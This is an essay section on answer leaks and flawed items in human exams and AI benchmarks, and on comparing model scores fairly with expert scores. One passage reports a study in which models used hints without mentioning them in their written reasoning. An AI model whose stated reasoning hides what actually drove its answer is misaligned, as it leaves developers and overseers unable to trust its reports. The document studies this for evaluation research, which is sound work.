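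Audits of real exams have larger samples but weaker designs. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, examined four medical school exams with 219 questions. Three raters who didn't know how students had performed judged 100 of the questions to be flawed. Downing then calculated who would have passed on the sound questions alone and on the flawed ones alone. Of 749 exam results, 646 were passes on the sound questions and 574 were passes on the flawed ones. These included 102 passes on only the sound questions and 30 on only the flawed ones.

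Downing concludes that flawed questions may have wrongly failed 10% to 15% of students. That seems too high, because the students took the whole exam, not just the flawed half. There were 637 passes on the whole exams, only nine fewer than on the sound questions alone. One exam had 18 fewer passes with the flawed questions included, while the other three had slightly more.

Most of the faults in Downing's exams were unfocused or negatively phrased questions, so this audit provides little evidence about cues. Measurement Research Associates found a bigger effect in a certification exam, where 52% of candidates would have passed if scored on all the questions and 71% if scored on only the unflawed ones. It set the pass mark at an arbitrary 65%. It also blames negative phrasing and questions that ask candidates to judge several statements as true or false.

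Flawed questions seemed to help weaker students in a study of ten nursing tests in Hong Kong. Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, compared results on each full test with results on its unflawed questions. On the full tests, 94.3% of students passed and 14.5% scored at least 80%. On the unflawed questions, 90.6% passed and 20.9% scored at least 80%. Cues may have helped students who were guessing, while confusing wording may have led students who knew the material to answer incorrectly.

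A simpler possible explanation is that removing almost half of the questions makes the test shorter, and luck affects scores more on a short test. That alone would put more students at both the bottom and the top. A fairer check would be to remove the same number of questions at random and see whether the results changed as much.

Moore's *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* argues that studies of flawed questions disagree because they combine faults that make different mental demands, and the effects cancel out. The experiment by Pham and colleagues fits this view, since some faults changed scores by 8 points or more, but average scores on the flawed and sound halves of the exam were nearly equal.

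### Why a model and a person may use a leak differently

People differ in how well they use cues to answer test questions, but this skill is hard to separate from knowledge of the subject. Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, gave a practice version of the TOEFL, an English test, to 390 candidates in China. Between 48% and 64% of the listening and reading items were open to test-wise strategies, and candidates did better on those items than on the rest. Yang then asked 23 test-wise and 17 less test-wise candidates to think aloud as they worked. The test-wise group used cues more logically and got more answers right, but they also knew more English.

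Whether training helps is also unclear. In *Creating assessments as an active learning strategy*, students who had learned to write multiple-choice questions said they could spot poor questions and likely answers, but this was self-reported. Studies of exam coaching have found anything from sizeable gains to losses, and coaching often teaches the subject as well as the technique.

The strongest models are much better than the others at finding the correct answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested 18 models on a Ukrainian exam for appellate judges with the questions hidden. He first removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, which left 8,128. Some models favour one answer letter, so he used the score each model would get from that habit alone as its baseline. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 percentage points above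 its baseline and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0 above. Fourteen of the models scored no more than 3.1 points above theirs.

Rejecting wrong options without seeing the question depends partly on legal knowledge. In one wrong option, a child under 14 may carry out "various everyday transactions", where the word in the law is "minor". A model that knows the law can reject this option without the question, and a judge probably could too. Ovcharov didn't test people, so the results don't show how experts compare with models at this.

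Pham and colleagues allowed 120 minutes for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, and Downing's students had enough time to finish. Neither study varied the time limit. A short limit could make people miss a hint buried in the context, but it could also make them rely more on obvious cues. For models, the nearest equivalent is how much reasoning they do before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6 points higher on Ovcharov's options-only test at its default reasoning setting than at its lowest, on the 385 items it completed at both settings.

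**Long contexts.** A person may skim a page of methods and miss the sentence that reveals the answer. A model receives the whole page but can still fail to use a sentence in the middle of a long text, as NoLiMa showed for models from 2024 and early 2025. NoLiMa did not compare these models with people reading the same texts, so leaks in long contexts could favour either side.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) gave models correct and misleading hints on mathematics and logic problems. Correct hints helped most on hard problems, and misleading hints lowered accuracy on some of the other problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more sensitive than GPT-4o to both kinds of hint. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so developers can't rely on that reasoning to tell whether a leak helped. Human experts who suspect a trick might ignore correct hints as well as misleading ones,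 but the study didn't test people.

In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, participants often benefited from hints about familiar things, but hints about unfamiliar concepts helped less. For example, "Consider metals that are commonly used in everyday items like foil and cans" worked well for the question about the Earth's most abundant metal. Models know something about almost every subject, so they may be able to use hints that only a specialist would understand. Human experts would be at less of a disadvantage to models when answering questions in their own field.

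### Model scores with and without flagged items

Ovcharov also scored the models with the questions visible, on 200 flagged items (those Haiku could usually answer from the options alone) and 400 unflagged items. The table gives percent accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Unflagged items | Flagged items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 90.5 | 16.5 |
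| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8 | 84.5 | 17.7 |
| Nova Pro | 58.0 | 73.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0 | 79.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.2 | 74.5 | 27.3 |

GPT-5.6 is the best of these models at answering from the options, yet it gains almost nothing on the flagged items because it would get nearly all the answers right without the leaks. Gemma gains the most. These gains probably overstate the effect of the leaks, since an item that Haiku can answer without the question may also be easy for other reasons.

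About 32% of the exam's 11,990 items are flagged. Weighting each model's scores on flagged and unflagged items by their share of the exam gives GPT-5.6 about 96% overall and Gemma about 56%, a gap of 40 points, compared with 49 on the unflagged items alone. Among the 12 models other than Haiku, the only change in ranking from removing the flagged items would be Llama 3.3 70B's fall from fifth to seventh. The two models that would pass it score within about a point of it on the unflagged items, a difference well within sampling error.

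*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of questions about images, also found that rankings were stable. It started with 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and removed 9,465 that five models could often answer without the image, then 4,954 that nearly every model got right with the image and 1,569 with other faults. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

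Removing items that almost everyone gets right lowers the average score even if none of them leak, so the fall in the average doesn't measure leakage. Some of the items that models answered without the image needed only general knowledge, not a leaked answer. Items that nearly every model gets right also hardly affect the order of the models, which helps explain why the ranking stayed stable.

Removing faults other than leaks can raise scores. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults, such as contradictory instructions or a wrong gold answer, in 25.7% of them. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major faults. Removing faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2,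 which tests command-line work, and changed the ranking of some models. If a developer removes leaks and unsolvable tasks in one step, the two effects can cancel out and go unnoticed in the average score.

Misleading context has the opposite effect to a leak and lowers a model's score. Xia and colleagues found that 5% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Lite proposed a wrong fix. Suppose misleading context in 5% of the items in the worked case reduces the model's accuracy on those items from 20% to zero. Its overall score would fall from 27% to 26%. Experts who recognise the bad advice would score the same as before. A developer should therefore count misleading items separately from leaking ones.

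These comparisons are all between models. Leaks seldom change how models rank, perhaps because models have similar habits and use the same leaks, so their scores rise together. People have less in common with models, so a stable ranking of models is weak evidence that a comparison between models and experts is sound.

### Comparing models and experts fairly

Models and experts should answer identical versions of every item, with the same context, options and background knowledge. If a developer repairs an item after the experts have answered it, their earlier answers to it no longer count. Models and experts should also have the same access to web search, because a model that can look up leaked answers is taking a different test from an expert who can't.

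No test-taker in the comparison should help choose which items the developer flags. For example, Haiku helped Ovcharov's filter select items, and the filter kept those on which Haiku preferred a wrong option. With the questions hidden, Haiku scored only 20.4% on these items, below the 25% expected from guessing. A comparison on them would be unfair to Haiku and to models that make similar choices.

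Scores on flagged and unflagged items should appear separately, each with a *confidence interval*, a range that allows for the luck of which items are in the test. Suppose the benchmark in the worked case has 400 items, 40 of which leak, and the checks have flagged exactly those 40. These are approximate 95% intervals for the model's lead over the experts:

| Items | Model | Experts | Model's lead | Interval |
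|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 27% | 23% | 4 points | −2 to 10 |
| 360 unflagged | 20% | 20% | 0 points | −6 to 6 |
| 40 flagged | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 22 to 58 |

The overall scores don't clearly show that the model is ahead. The separate scores show that its lead comes from the flagged items. The true intervals would be wider if a few experts each answered many items, because the result would then also depend on which experts took part.

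Real checks miss some leaks. If a check found only 30 of the 40 leaked items, the other 10 would remain among the 370 unflagged items. They would raise the model's score on those 370 by about 1.9 points and the experts' score by 0.8, so the model would still appear about a point better than equally good experts.

Removing leaks can also make a comparison less precise and change what it measures. Yang and colleagues compared bug reports from SWE-bench Verified with similar reports from outside it, and dropped both reports in a pair if either named a correct file. This treated the two sets equally but, with one other exclusion, reduced 199 pairs to 100. The remaining benchmark reports averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for the dropped ones, so the comparison applied mainly to short reports. GPT-4.1 did 10 points better on the benchmark reports, but the interval ran from −3 to 23, so the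 result was inconclusive.

A developer who has kept the original text of repaired items can avoid this problem by using the design of the medical students' mock exam. For each item, half of the experts answer the leaking version and half answer the repaired one, while a model can answer both in separate runs. With 40 repaired items, each expert would see 20 in the leaking version and 20 in the repaired version. If the repairs removed only the leaks, the difference in scores between the two versions estimates how much the leaks help the experts and the model, without assuming that leaking items are as hard as the rest.
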